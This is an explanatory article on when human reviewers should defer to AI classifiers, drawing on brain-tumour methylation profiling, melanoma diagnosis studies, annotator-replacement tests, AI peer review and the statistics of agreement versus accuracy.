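# When Human Reviewers Should Defer to AI Classifiers on Fine-Grained Judgements

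## What it means to defer to a classifier

An AI classifier uses data such as an image or a laboratory measurement to assign a case to a category. Many classifiers work alongside a human reviewer, who can accept, change or reject the verdict. In some fields the classifier appears to sort closely similar cases more accurately than its reviewers do, which raises the question of whose verdict should stand when they disagree. A reviewer who lets the classifier's verdict stand defers to it, and one who replaces it with another overrides it. Deference without checking is a stronger form, in which the reviewer acts on the verdict without forming any judgement of the case.

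*Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel et al., 2018) describes two brain tumours that looked like one type under the microscope but were assigned to another by a classifier. The classifier works from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on the tumour's DNA that reflects the kind of cell the tumour grew from, and does not use the microscope slide. The first tumour looked like a low-grade tumour, a grade II diffuse astrocytoma, but the classifier assigned it to glioblastoma, which is highly malignant. The final diagnosis was glioblastoma. The second tumour looked like a glioblastoma, but the classifier assigned it to pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma, a rarer type. Its chromosomes fitted either diagnosis, and it lacked a mutation that would have supported the classifier's result. The team could not settle on a diagnosis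 and included both findings in the report.

A larger series suggests that such disputes usually end in the classifier's favour. Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, ran the classifier on 1,104 tumours while pathologists, who did not see its output, diagnosed the same tumours by standard methods. The classifier's confidence was high enough to assign a diagnosis to 977 of them. The pathologists' diagnosis matched in 838 cases and differed in 139. The team re-examined the disputed tumours with further molecular tests, such as gene sequencing, and changed the diagnosis to the classifier's in 129. In the other 10, the tests did not resolve the conflict and the team kept the pathologist's diagnosis. Most of the changes mattered to the patient, since 92 of the 129 tumours moved to a different grade.

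The split of 129 to 10 does not measure how often the pathologist or the classifier is right. The re-examination covered only the disputed tumours, so it would have missed any error that both made. The series also contained an unusual number of rare and difficult cases. Because the classifier works from different material than the pathologist, its success does not show that a classifier reading the same slide would do as well.

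### Why experts disagree about fine-grained categories

Fine-grained classification means sorting cases into categories that differ only in small details, so trained people often disagree. Computer-vision researchers use the term for subdivisions of one broader category, such as breeds of dog or species of bird. *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2021) attributes the difficulty to small differences between categories and large variation within them, in pose, scale and so on. The variation that a reviewer should ignore can therefore be larger than the difference that decides the case. A further problem in medicine is that the categories often divide a continuum, so someone has to choose the cutoffs.

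Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, asked 187 American pathologists to sort skin biopsy slides of moles and melanomas into five classes, from harmless (class I) to thicker invasive melanoma (class V). At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same slides again without being told they had seen them before. They gave a slide the same class as before 67% of the time. For slides they had first put in class II, which includes moderately abnormal moles, they did so 35% of the time. Two pathologists reading the same slide agreed 55% of the time.

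Those figures limit how accurate the pathologists could have been, even without knowing the correct diagnoses. When a pathologist assigns the same slide to two different classes, at least one of them is wrong, so average accuracy on these slides cannot have exceeded about 83%. The classes also lead to different treatment. Class II calls at most for a further excision of less than 5 mm, while class IV calls for a margin of at least 1 cm. However, the study included a much larger share of difficult slides than a pathologist would normally see, and agreement was much better at the two ends of the scale.

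Experienced reviewers also disagree. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight expert pathologists agreed unanimously on 53.5% of 792 suspicious lesions. Of the 73 lesions that ended up labelled as non-invasive melanoma, they agreed unanimously on 10.

### The basic terms, with one table of counts

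To score a verdict, a study needs a reference standard, which is whatever it counts as the right answer. Elmore and colleagues used the consensus of three experienced skin pathologists. Merging their five classes into two, invasive melanoma (classes IV and V) and everything else, gives these counts of individual readings:

| | Panel: invasive | Panel: not invasive | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pathologist: invasive | 3,093 | 165 | 3,258 |
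| Pathologist: not invasive | 1,359 | 4,359 | 5,718 |
| Total | 4,452 | 4,524 | 8,976 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases correctly called positive, here 3,093 out of 4,452, or 69%. Specificity is the share of negative cases correctly called negative, here 4,359 out of 4,524, or 96%. Both would be calculated the same way for a classifier.

A reviewer most wants to know how likely the verdict in front of her is to be right. Neither number measures this, because it also depends on the mix of cases. In the table, 95% of the "invasive" readings match the panel, but about half of the readings were of slides that the panel considered invasive. In ordinary practice only about 4% of such biopsies are invasive, and reweighting the counts to that mix lowers the figure to about 77%.

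The panel looked at the same kind of evidence as the pathologists it was judging, so its consensus is a reference standard but not an independent ground truth. An independent ground truth is a right answer established by something other than the kind of judgement being tested, such as a laboratory test or a later outcome. A classifier that detected something the panel had missed would be marked wrong. Elmore and colleagues note that no biological reference standard exists for these lesions.

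Brain tumour diagnoses are easier to check, because gene sequencing can often confirm or contradict them. But for most of the finest subdivisions, methylation profiling is the only method available, according to Capper and colleagues' practical guide. Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*, report 95% accuracy for a version of the methylation classifier with 184 subclasses. Methylation profiling has also become part of the official definitions, and the World Health Organization now lists it as desirable or even essential for diagnosing several tumour types. Comparing the classifier with pathologists is partly circular when the classifier's own method helps define the correct diagnosis.

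Most classifiers produce a score for each category and give a verdict only when the score passes a threshold that someone has to choose. On the reference tumours, sensitivity and specificity were best balanced at a threshold of 0.84, and specificity peaked at 0.96. The Heidelberg team settled on 0.9, midway between the two, after trying the classifier on some further cases. A stricter threshold yields fewer false verdicts but leaves more tumours without a verdict. At 0.9, 127 of the 1,104 tumours in the series matched no class.

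A classifier's raw score may need to be converted before it can be read as a probability. The brain-tumour classifier consists of 10,000 decision trees, each of which assigns the tumour to a class, and the raw score is the number of trees that favour a given class. Raw scores run higher for some classes than for others, so Capper and colleagues fitted a second statistical model that converts them into probabilities. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the verdicts prove right. *Methylation array profiling of adult brain tumours*, which reports one large centre's experience with the classifier, explains that of the tumours with a score of 90% for a class, 90% should belong to it.

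Calibration matters for deference because the score is often a reviewer's only sign of how far to trust a particular verdict. Statisticians have formal tests for calibration, but a well-calibrated classifier is not necessarily useful. One that gave every skin biopsy a 4% probability of invasive melanoma would be close to perfectly calibrated in ordinary practice and would not distinguish one biopsy from another.

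### Four ways to divide the work

How much a reviewer defers depends partly on the arrangement in which she works. There are four main ones:

- Advice: the reviewer decides the case, with the classifier's verdict as one piece of evidence.
- Required confirmation: the classifier proposes a verdict, which takes effect only when the reviewer approves it.
- Selective automation: the classifier decides the cases on which it is confident, and people decide the rest.
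- Full automation: the classifier decides every case, and people at most audit the results afterwards.

Published scales classify deference in different ways. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) lists six levels of autonomy, from no AI to AI that works without human involvement. The levels in between include AI that recommends and AI whose output a human confirms. Selective automation fits awkwardly on such a scale because the same system can have full autonomy over one case and none over the next. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) also separates designs in which the AI goes first from those in which it follows the human. The order matters because a reviewer who has already seen the AI's verdict may find it hard to form an independent one.

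What people do can differ from the formal arrangement. A reviewer who is assigned to confirm verdicts but approves each one after a glance is deferring without checking, regardless of what the procedure requires. Conversely, an adviser with no formal authority to decide may have the final say in practice.

The term "deferral" can also be confusing, because machine-learning researchers often use it in the opposite sense, to mean that the AI abstains and hands the case to a person. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) uses "AI deferral" this way. Such a system is a form of selective automation if the AI's other verdicts take effect automatically, and a form of advice if a clinician still decides every case.

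Selective automation uses the classifier's confidence to decide which cases need a person. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a rule that accepts the AI's answer when its most probable option is much more probable than the next, and otherwise keeps the human's answer. This approach doesn't catch errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

### A single verdict and a policy

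A reviewer can defer to a classifier on a single case, or a laboratory can adopt a policy of deferring on a whole class of cases. The two need different justifications. On a single case, the reviewer has to judge whether the classifier's verdict is right, and anything peculiar to the case is relevant. A policy is fixed in advance and is judged by how many errors it produces across all the cases it covers, compared with the alternatives, so a good policy can still give the wrong answer in an individual case.

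Capper and colleagues wrote down policies of this kind for recurring conflicts, and the rules do not all favour the classifier:

- Some astrocytomas of a higher grade lack a mutation in the IDH genes. If the classifier assigns such a tumour to glioblastoma, the laboratory generally follows it.
- If the tumour looks low-grade and its cells are dividing slowly, the laboratory accepts the same verdict only when the chromosomes show changes typical of glioblastoma. Otherwise the report describes the tumour without naming a definite type.
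- If the chromosomes show the paired loss that defines an oligodendroglioma but the top score is for astrocytoma, the laboratory overrides the classifier. Samples with few tumour cells are known to push the scores in that direction.

The team offered these as working suggestions because it lacked firmer evidence, but the suggestions do show that a policy can be narrow and can specify in advance the extra test that decides a dispute.

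A policy of deference must also specify which cases it covers. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* tested two methylation classifiers on samples from 96 children, 11 of whom had lesions that were not tumours. Both classifiers occasionally gave such lesions a confident label, so a person or another test has to establish that the sample contains a tumour before the policy can apply. Someone also has to check for sample mix-ups. The Heidelberg laboratory compares each patient's recorded sex with the sex predicted from the DNA, and looks for contamination between samples. A person can carry out these checks, which help determine whether the policy covers the case, and still defer to the classifier on the diagnosis.

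Philosophers disagree about what should happen to a person's own reasons when she defers. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes preemptionism, the view that a proven authority's verdict replaces those reasons. The argument for it is that if the classifier is reliably better than the reviewer, mixing in her own opinion will probably make the judgement less accurate. Lange rejects this view, mainly because the AI may have missed something the user knows and gives few signs when it goes wrong. He prefers to treat the verdict as one weighty reason among others. He would still defer by default, except when the case lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

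A laboratory can write the limits of the classifier's domain and its known errors into a policy beforehand. Evidence the classifier missed is harder to cover in advance, because someone usually has to look at the case to find it, and then they are no longer deferring without checking. The exception for a rival authority doesn't help a reviewer whose own record is clearly worse than the classifier's. She would need to point to something the classifier lacked, because her disagreement alone is not a reason to override it.

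### Two questions

Whether a policy of deference is reasonable depends on two questions. Is the classifier better than the reviewer on the cases in question? If so, does a human check still improve the result?

A classifier that is more accurate than people overall may still be less accurate on some cases. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained thirteen image classifiers on error-prone human labels. The classifiers scored between 84.5% and 90.0%, and the people who had supplied the labels scored about 82%. But the people did better on images where the classifiers had low confidence, and using a human answer for those images raised every classifier's accuracy by roughly three to five percentage points. This result may not hold for fine-grained categories, because the images showed everyday things such as cats and trucks.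 The people also gave their answers on their own, and they may answer differently when they know that the AI has abstained. In the experiment on selective prediction, clinicians who knew this missed more positive cases.

Having a person check the classifier's verdict can also make judgements less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's verdict as fresh evidence when it partly repeats what she already knows. In this model, once the AI is capable enough, it performs better alone than the person does with or without its help. If the two draw on largely the same information, this happens as soon as the AI is more capable than the person. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds how much the person trusts the AI to a similar model, and likewise finds that assistance helps under some conditions and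 hurts under others, and that some conditions favour automation.

By this reasoning, a second look at the same slide is the kind of check least likely to help. The re-examination of the 139 disputed brain tumours, by contrast, used molecular tests that the original diagnosis had not.

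## What agreement with human labels can and cannot show

Researchers evaluating a classifier often have no molecular test to settle disputes, so they report how often its labels match labels from experts. If the experts are nearly always right, this match rate is close to the classifier's accuracy. But experts are often wrong on fine-grained categories, so a classifier that is more accurate than they are can appear less accurate.

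### When errors are independent

Suppose there are two categories. The classifier is right in a share *a* of cases and the expert in a share *h*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the classifier is no more likely to go wrong on the cases the expert gets wrong than on any others. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

With an expert who is right 80% of the time and a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the cases divide as follows:

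| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier right | 76% | 19% | 95% |
| Classifier wrong | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The classifier and the expert agree on 77% of cases. Two such experts would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A researcher who treated one expert's labels as the right answers would report that the classifier was 77% accurate, which is lower than the expert's actual accuracy of 80%. The expert would be wrong in 19 of every 23 disagreements.

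Even a perfect classifier would agree with this expert only 80% of the time. Each extra point of classifier accuracy raises agreement by only 2*h* − 1 points, or 0.6 here. If the expert were right only half the time, agreement would stay at 50% however accurate the classifier was.

The experts' 68% agreement with each other is a more useful benchmark for the classifier than 100%. If errors are independent and the experts are equally accurate and better than chance, a classifier that agrees with them more than 68% of the time must be more accurate than they are.

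Many studies use the majority vote of a panel instead of one expert. If three of these experts vote independently, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. That is better than any one of them but still worse than the classifier. This panel would mark 14.4% of the classifier's verdicts wrong, but about two-thirds of those verdicts would be correct. A panel of five such experts would be right 94.2% of the time, and it would take seven (96.7%) to beat the classifier.

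### When errors are shared

In practice, experts' errors are correlated, because experts learn from the same textbooks and colleagues, and because some cases mislead almost everyone. A classifier trained on experts' labels can learn their mistakes too. In the extreme case, a system that copied the 80% expert exactly would score 100% against her labels while being right 80% of the time. The 95% classifier would score 77%, so ranking the two systems by agreement would put the worse one first.

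Agreement still limits how far apart two accuracies can be, whatever the pattern of errors. When one party is right about a case and the other is wrong, they disagree, so their accuracies cannot differ by more than their rate of disagreement. A classifier that agrees with an 80% accurate expert on 90% of cases must be between 70% and 90% accurate. Very high agreement is therefore good evidence that a classifier is about as accurate as the experts, but it also means the classifier cannot be much better. A 95% accurate classifier could agree with the same expert on at most 85% of cases.

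### More than two categories

With more categories, two wrong verdicts can differ from each other. If *q* is the chance that they coincide when both parties are wrong, the formula becomes:

agreement = *ah* + *q*(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

If there are *K* categories and errors fall evenly across the wrong ones, *q* is 1/(*K* − 1). With five categories, the classifier and the expert would agree on 76.25% of cases instead of 77%, and two experts on 65% instead of 68%.

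The effect on panels is larger. With five categories and evenly spread errors, three experts who are each right 80% of the time reach a wrong majority in about 3% of cases, compared with 10.4% when there are two categories. In about another 7.5% of cases they give three different answers, so the researcher can see that the case is doubtful.

Fine-grained categories offer little of this protection, because errors tend to fall on the one or two categories most like the right one. If two experts both misread a tumour that closely resembles one other type, they will probably both choose that type. *q* is then close to 1, and the panel does about as badly as it would with two categories, however long the official list is.

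### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Statisticians can sometimes estimate accuracy from the labels alone by using latent-class models, which treat the true category as unobserved. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known version in 1979.

The two-category case shows why this can work. The agreement formula can be rearranged as:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*h* − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If two experts agree with each other on 68% of cases and each agrees with the classifier on 77%, the left-hand side is 0.36 for the two experts and 0.54 for each expert paired with the classifier. For the classifier, 2*a* − 1 is then √(0.54 × 0.54 / 0.36) = 0.9, so its accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives 80% for each expert. These results match the accuracies the example started from, and calculating them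 did not require knowing the correct answer to any case.

Dawid and Skene's model is more general because it gives every rater a table of how often that rater applies each label to each true category, so a rater can be good at one category and poor at another. The fitting procedure starts with a guess at the true categories, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's table. It then uses the tables to recalculate how probable each category is for each case, giving more weight to raters who err less, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Fitting the model takes a lot of data when there are many categories, because each rater's table has 20 free entries with five categories and more than 33,000 with the 184 subclasses of the brain-tumour classifier.

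The basic model also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true category. Suppose the experts are still 80% accurate but share many of their mistakes, so that they agree with each other on 90% of cases. The classifier is still 95% accurate and its errors are unrelated to theirs, so it still agrees with each expert on 77% of cases. The same calculation now gives an accuracy of 94.7% for the experts and 80.2% for the classifier, nearly swapping their true accuracies.

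With three raters and two categories, the data cannot reveal this problem. The model has seven unknowns (how common the positive category is, plus each rater's sensitivity and specificity), and the eight possible vote patterns supply exactly seven independent frequencies, which leaves none to test the model's assumption. More raters make some checks possible. But if five experts all disagree with the classifier on a certain kind of case, the labels alone don't show whether the experts share a mistake or the classifier is wrong.

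### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Researchers who use large language models to label text or images often want to know something narrower, namely whether the model can stand in for one of the people who would otherwise do the labelling. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test for this. At least three annotators label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and so does the model. The test then has five steps:

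1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the left-out annotator.
2. Find the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as the left-out annotator's, and the proportion on which the annotator's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's proportion, because the model is cheaper, and test whether the model's proportion is significantly higher than the result.
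4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
5. Pass the model if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. This scale makes sense for deciding how to spend a labelling budget, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to defer to a classifier, because it makes the test easiest to pass where the humans are most skilled. In simulations, Calderon and colleagues found that a model exactly as error-prone as the annotators passed with an allowance of 0.2 on fewer than 50 items, but did not pass with an allowance below 0.1. On real data, nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05.

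A more basic limitation is that the test uses the annotators' labels as its only standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with discrete categories, a model that reproduces the majority vote gets the highest possible score, an average proportion of 1 in the second step. It gets that score even when the majority is wrong.

With a panel of three independent 80% experts and two categories, a system that copied one of the experts would also score 1, while the 95% classifier would score about 0.97. Given enough items, the copy would pass even with no allowance, because it beats the two experts it does not copy. A real classifier cannot see the panel's labels, but one that has learned from a panel member's past labels could partly reproduce that member's judgements.

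Passing the test for one judgement is also weak evidence that a model will pass for another. In one of the ten datasets, undergraduates had scored images of skin lesions on several features. The models passed the test for colour features, such as the number of colours present, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

Calderon and colleagues describe a different version for researchers who want to show that a model outperforms people. It replaces the remaining annotators with known right answers and sets the allowance to zero. It also counts how many people the model beats, because an average can mislead. A model that scores 70 on an exam is above the average of three people who score 80, 80 and 20, but it has beaten only one of them.

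### Annotators who label different items

The original test requires the same annotators to label a common set of items, and many datasets don't meet that condition. Crowd workers may label only a few items each, and some datasets don't record who supplied which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version that doesn't require annotators' identities.

Their test draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks a panel of three human labels for each item. It then makes a second panel by replacing one of the three labels with the model's. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for each panel, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The test does this many times (300 in their experiments). The model passes if replacing a human label lowers alpha by less than a set margin in at least about 95% of the runs.

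The margin is normally a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the margin is 0.04 and the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56.

Some evidence links passing to accuracy. In simulations with 200 items and known right answers, 98% of the models that were less error-prone than the annotators passed, compared with about 1% of the more error-prone ones. Omar and colleagues could also check one real dataset, CIFAR-10H, which contains everyday images with established labels. The human annotators averaged 94% accuracy on it. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least this accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This result is encouraging, but people are very good at recognising everyday objects, so it is only weak evidence about categories on which experts are often wrong.

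Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. The test is also somewhat harder to pass for a classifier that lacks its reviewers' biases, which is the kind most worth deferring to. In their simulations, when only the humans tended to choose a particular wrong label, the share of better models that passed fell to 91%.

The test's margin grows with human disagreement, so a model that labels at random can start to pass when human alpha falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

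Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models and 20 datasets. With the default prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, and in 49 of those 71, agreement within the panel was higher when the model's label was included than when it was not. They take such cases as a sign that the model is better than another annotator from the same pool. That follows from the agreement formula if the errors are independent, but the labels cannot show that they are.

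Passing either test therefore justifies using the model in place of one more annotator, but it doesn't show that the model is more accurate than the annotators, and a laboratory could not use it to justify letting a classifier overrule its experts.

### Re-examining the disagreements

A more direct approach is to check which was right when the classifier and the labels disagree. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) did this on a small scale in a 2026 revision of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, their study of fact-checking. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, classify 5,000 statements as true or false, and its answers matched the database's labels 86.4% of the time. They then audited 20 randomly chosen mismatches by hand. The label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, and the model was wrong in the other eight.

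If that share holds for all the mismatches, and every doubtful label counts in the model's favour, its accuracy rises from 86.4% to about 95%. With a sample of only 20, anything from about 91% to 97% is plausible. Counting ambiguous labels in the model's favour is also generous, since an ambiguous statement may have no right answer. Even so, the measured error rate was probably at least 1.5 times the real one.

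Wrong labels can account for many of a classifier's apparent errors even when most labels are sound. Agarwal and colleagues report that an earlier audit found very few wrong labels in the database as a whole. As a classifier improves, it makes fewer real errors, so the same number of wrong labels accounts for a larger share of its apparent errors. If the labels and the classifier are equally accurate and there are two categories, half of all disagreements come from wrong labels.

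Something similar happened in theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, and it got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers had at first counted as wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Physicists can settle such a dispute by rechecking the calculation, whereas a pathologist who re-examines a slide only produces another opinion.

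If the re-examination is reliable, auditing the disagreements is enough to show which party is more accurate. Cases that both get right or both get wrong add equally to the two totals, so they don't affect the difference. In the example at the start of this section, the classifier is right in 19 disagreements per hundred cases and the human in 4. This 15-point lead equals the gap between their accuracies of 95% and 80%. If the final diagnosis was right for every disputed brain tumour, the split of 129 to 10 puts the methylation classifier ahead by 119 of the 977 tumours it diagnosed, or about 12 percentage points.

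The audit does not show how accurate either party is in absolute terms. Correcting the labels only where the classifier disagrees with them can never lower its score, because errors both parties made stay hidden. In the two-category example, even a perfect audit would put the classifier at 96% when its true accuracy is 95%. The system that copied the expert would have no disagreements to audit and would keep its score of 100%. A researcher who wants the actual accuracy therefore has to re-examine a random sample of the agreements too. It also helps if the checkers don't know which verdict came from the AI.

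### When nobody knows the right answer

Some judgements have no right answer to check against, even later. Peer review of scientific papers is one example, and several studies in 2026 compared AI reviews with human ones. A review usually ends in a classification, since the reviewer recommends accepting or rejecting the paper.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) points out that matching those recommendations is a weak test of an AI reviewer. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI reviewer could therefore reject about half of the papers a committee accepted and still match that committee's decisions as well as a second committee did.

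Kim and colleagues compared individual criticisms instead. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a combination of the three, a reviewing system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct criticisms more often mattered and had good evidence.

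This is better evidence than matching verdicts, because a specialist can often check whether a criticism is correct by reading the paper. The comparison may still have favoured the AI somewhat. Its instructions limited it to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, so it may have kept to its strongest points. Each AI criticism also came with supporting quotations by design, which would help it on the question of evidence.

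King and Worthington (2026) relied more heavily on preferences in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 draft papers that academics had submitted to a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and GPT-5.5 judged which review of each draft was better. GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the review. Former journal editors who judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which reviews were the AI's also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

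An AI judge may simply prefer AI writing. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company for this reason, and tested for the problem by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. Li (2026) is not persuaded. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, he cites other researchers' criticism that AI models think alike, and argues that editors who had not read the papers closely could not judge the scientific depth of a review. Kim and colleagues found that reviews by two different AI models overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. This gives some support to the worry about AI judges, because models that notice the same problems may well miss the same ones too.

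How much a judge's preference shows depends on whose mistakes the judge shares. In the two-category example, suppose a second expert, also 80% accurate, decides who is right whenever the classifier and the first expert disagree. The classifier is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. If the second expert's errors are independent of both, she will side with the classifier in 16 of the 23, so her decisions will understate the classifier's lead but still favour the more accurate of the two. But a judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as one side will always agree with that side, whether it is a second expert who shares the first expert's mistakes or an AI judge that shares the classifier's.

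By this reasoning, the editors' preference is stronger evidence than GPT-5.5's, because editors probably share more blind spots with human reviewers than with Claude. The editors may still have been responding more to fluent writing than to sound criticism. King and Worthington tested accuracy more directly by checking the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They found no invented sources, and the rate of incorrect claims in the AI reviews was about a third of the rate in the human reviews. They did not measure whether papers improved more after an AI review.

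Studies that asked authors to compare human and AI reviews of their papers have given mixed results. Li describes a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In another, by Biswas and colleagues, authors at a large AI conference preferred the AI reviews on more of the criteria, but named weak judgement of the big picture as one of the AI reviews' main faults. Authors also have a stake in the result, and may favour whichever review requires less of them.

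When there are no right answers to check reviewers against, researchers can create some by planting errors for them to find. Li mentions a study in which Brian and colleagues did this with clinical trials and counted how many of the errors human and AI reviewers found. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but objects that the exercise has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

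## Comparisons scored against an independent ground truth

Researchers can know the right answers in advance by planting errors. They can also get the answers from a laboratory test or an official record. For example, a laboratory can look for tuberculosis bacteria in a patient's sputum, and a photographer's records show whether two portraits are of the same person. A classifier scored against such answers isn't marked down for being right when the experts are wrong. The comparison can still be unfair to the classifier or the experts in other ways.

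### What a fair comparison needs

The ground truth has to come from a method that uses neither the classifier's output nor the reviewers' judgements. Biopsy results are suitable for comparing a classifier with radiologists, because the pathologist examines tissue rather than the scan. They are not independent if the classifier is being compared with pathologists, since a biopsy result is itself a pathologist's judgement.

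The test cases also have to be new to the classifier. A classifier can do well on its training cases by memorising them, and it may do nearly as well on other cases from the same hospital, which come from the same scanners and similar patients. Developers can also inflate a score by trying several versions of a classifier on the test cases and reporting the best one. It is safest for an outside body to hold the test cases and run the classifier itself.

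The mix of cases can determine whether the classifier or the reviewer scores higher. Suppose the classifier is right on 96% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, while the reviewer is right on 98% and 70%. If half of the test cases are hard, the classifier scores 88% and the reviewer 84%. If only a tenth are hard, the classifier scores 94.4% and the reviewer 95.2%. Researchers often fill a test with hard cases because both sides get most of the easy ones right, but the result then applies only to a similar mix. A laboratory could still use that result to justify deferring to the classifier on hard cases alone, if it can identify them before it knows the answers.

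A test of whether a classifier or a radiologist reads a single image better should give both only that image. But a radiologist at work also has the patient's history and earlier scans, and can ask a colleague. Withholding these makes the comparison more even but less realistic. A hospital deciding whose verdict should stand needs to know how the classifier compares with radiologists who have everything they normally have.

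Finally, the reviewers in the study should be as skilled as the people whose judgement the classifier would replace. A classifier that beats junior doctors shouldn't overrule specialists on that evidence alone. But one that only matches specialists could be a large improvement for a clinic that has none.

### Testing the difference

When the classifier and the reviewer judge the same cases, the analysis should compare them case by case. Suppose that 1,000 cases divide like this:

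| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI right | 820 | 90 | 910 |
| AI wrong | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The AI is 91% accurate and the human 87%. Only the 140 disagreements affect this gap, so the question is whether their split of 90 to 50 could be luck. If the two were equally accurate, each of these 140 cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

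(90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 1,600 / 140 = 11.4

A value of at least 11.4 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the AI's lead of four percentage points is very unlikely to be luck. The true lead could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 6.3 points.

An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of cases would get a statistic of only about 8.2. This mistake loses more evidence when the two sides agree more often. Small studies have a worse problem. With the same proportions in 100 cases, the split would be 9 to 5 and the statistic 1.1, so a study that size would usually miss a real four-point lead.

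The brain-tumour series passes this test easily. If all its final diagnoses were correct, the split of 129 to 10 gives a statistic of about 102.

A significant lead in overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are cancers. When the AI and the human disagree, the AI could be right on 84 harmless cases and the human on 32, while the AI is right on only 6 cancers and the human on 18. The totals are still 90 and 50, but the AI finds 12 fewer cancers than the human. Running the test on the cancers alone gives a statistic of 6.0, this time in the human's favour. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately whenever one kind of error is more serious than the other.

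McNemar's test also compares the AI with one particular human. To draw conclusions about radiologists in general, researchers need to include several and account for differences between radiologists as well as between cases.

### Tuberculosis: software in place of human readers

The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that software may take the place of people in reading chest X-rays to screen for tuberculosis. Health workers have used these X-rays for decades, but many places lack trained readers, and readers often disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. Several companies sell software that gives each X-ray a score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1 depending on the product (Scott, 2025). The user chooses the threshold above which a person goes for further tests.

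WHO convened a group of experts to compare this software with human readers. The group considered the three products that had European safety certification by January 2020: CAD4TB, Lunit Insight CXR and qXR. Three independent evaluations had tested them for screening people who hadn't sought care, and three for triaging patients who came to a clinic with symptoms or other signs of risk.

The assessment met several of the conditions for a fair comparison. The correct answers came from microbiological tests, so neither the software's results nor the human readers' could influence them. WHO considered only evaluations based on X-ray libraries that developers could not use to build or test their software. The experts did not know which brand had produced which results.

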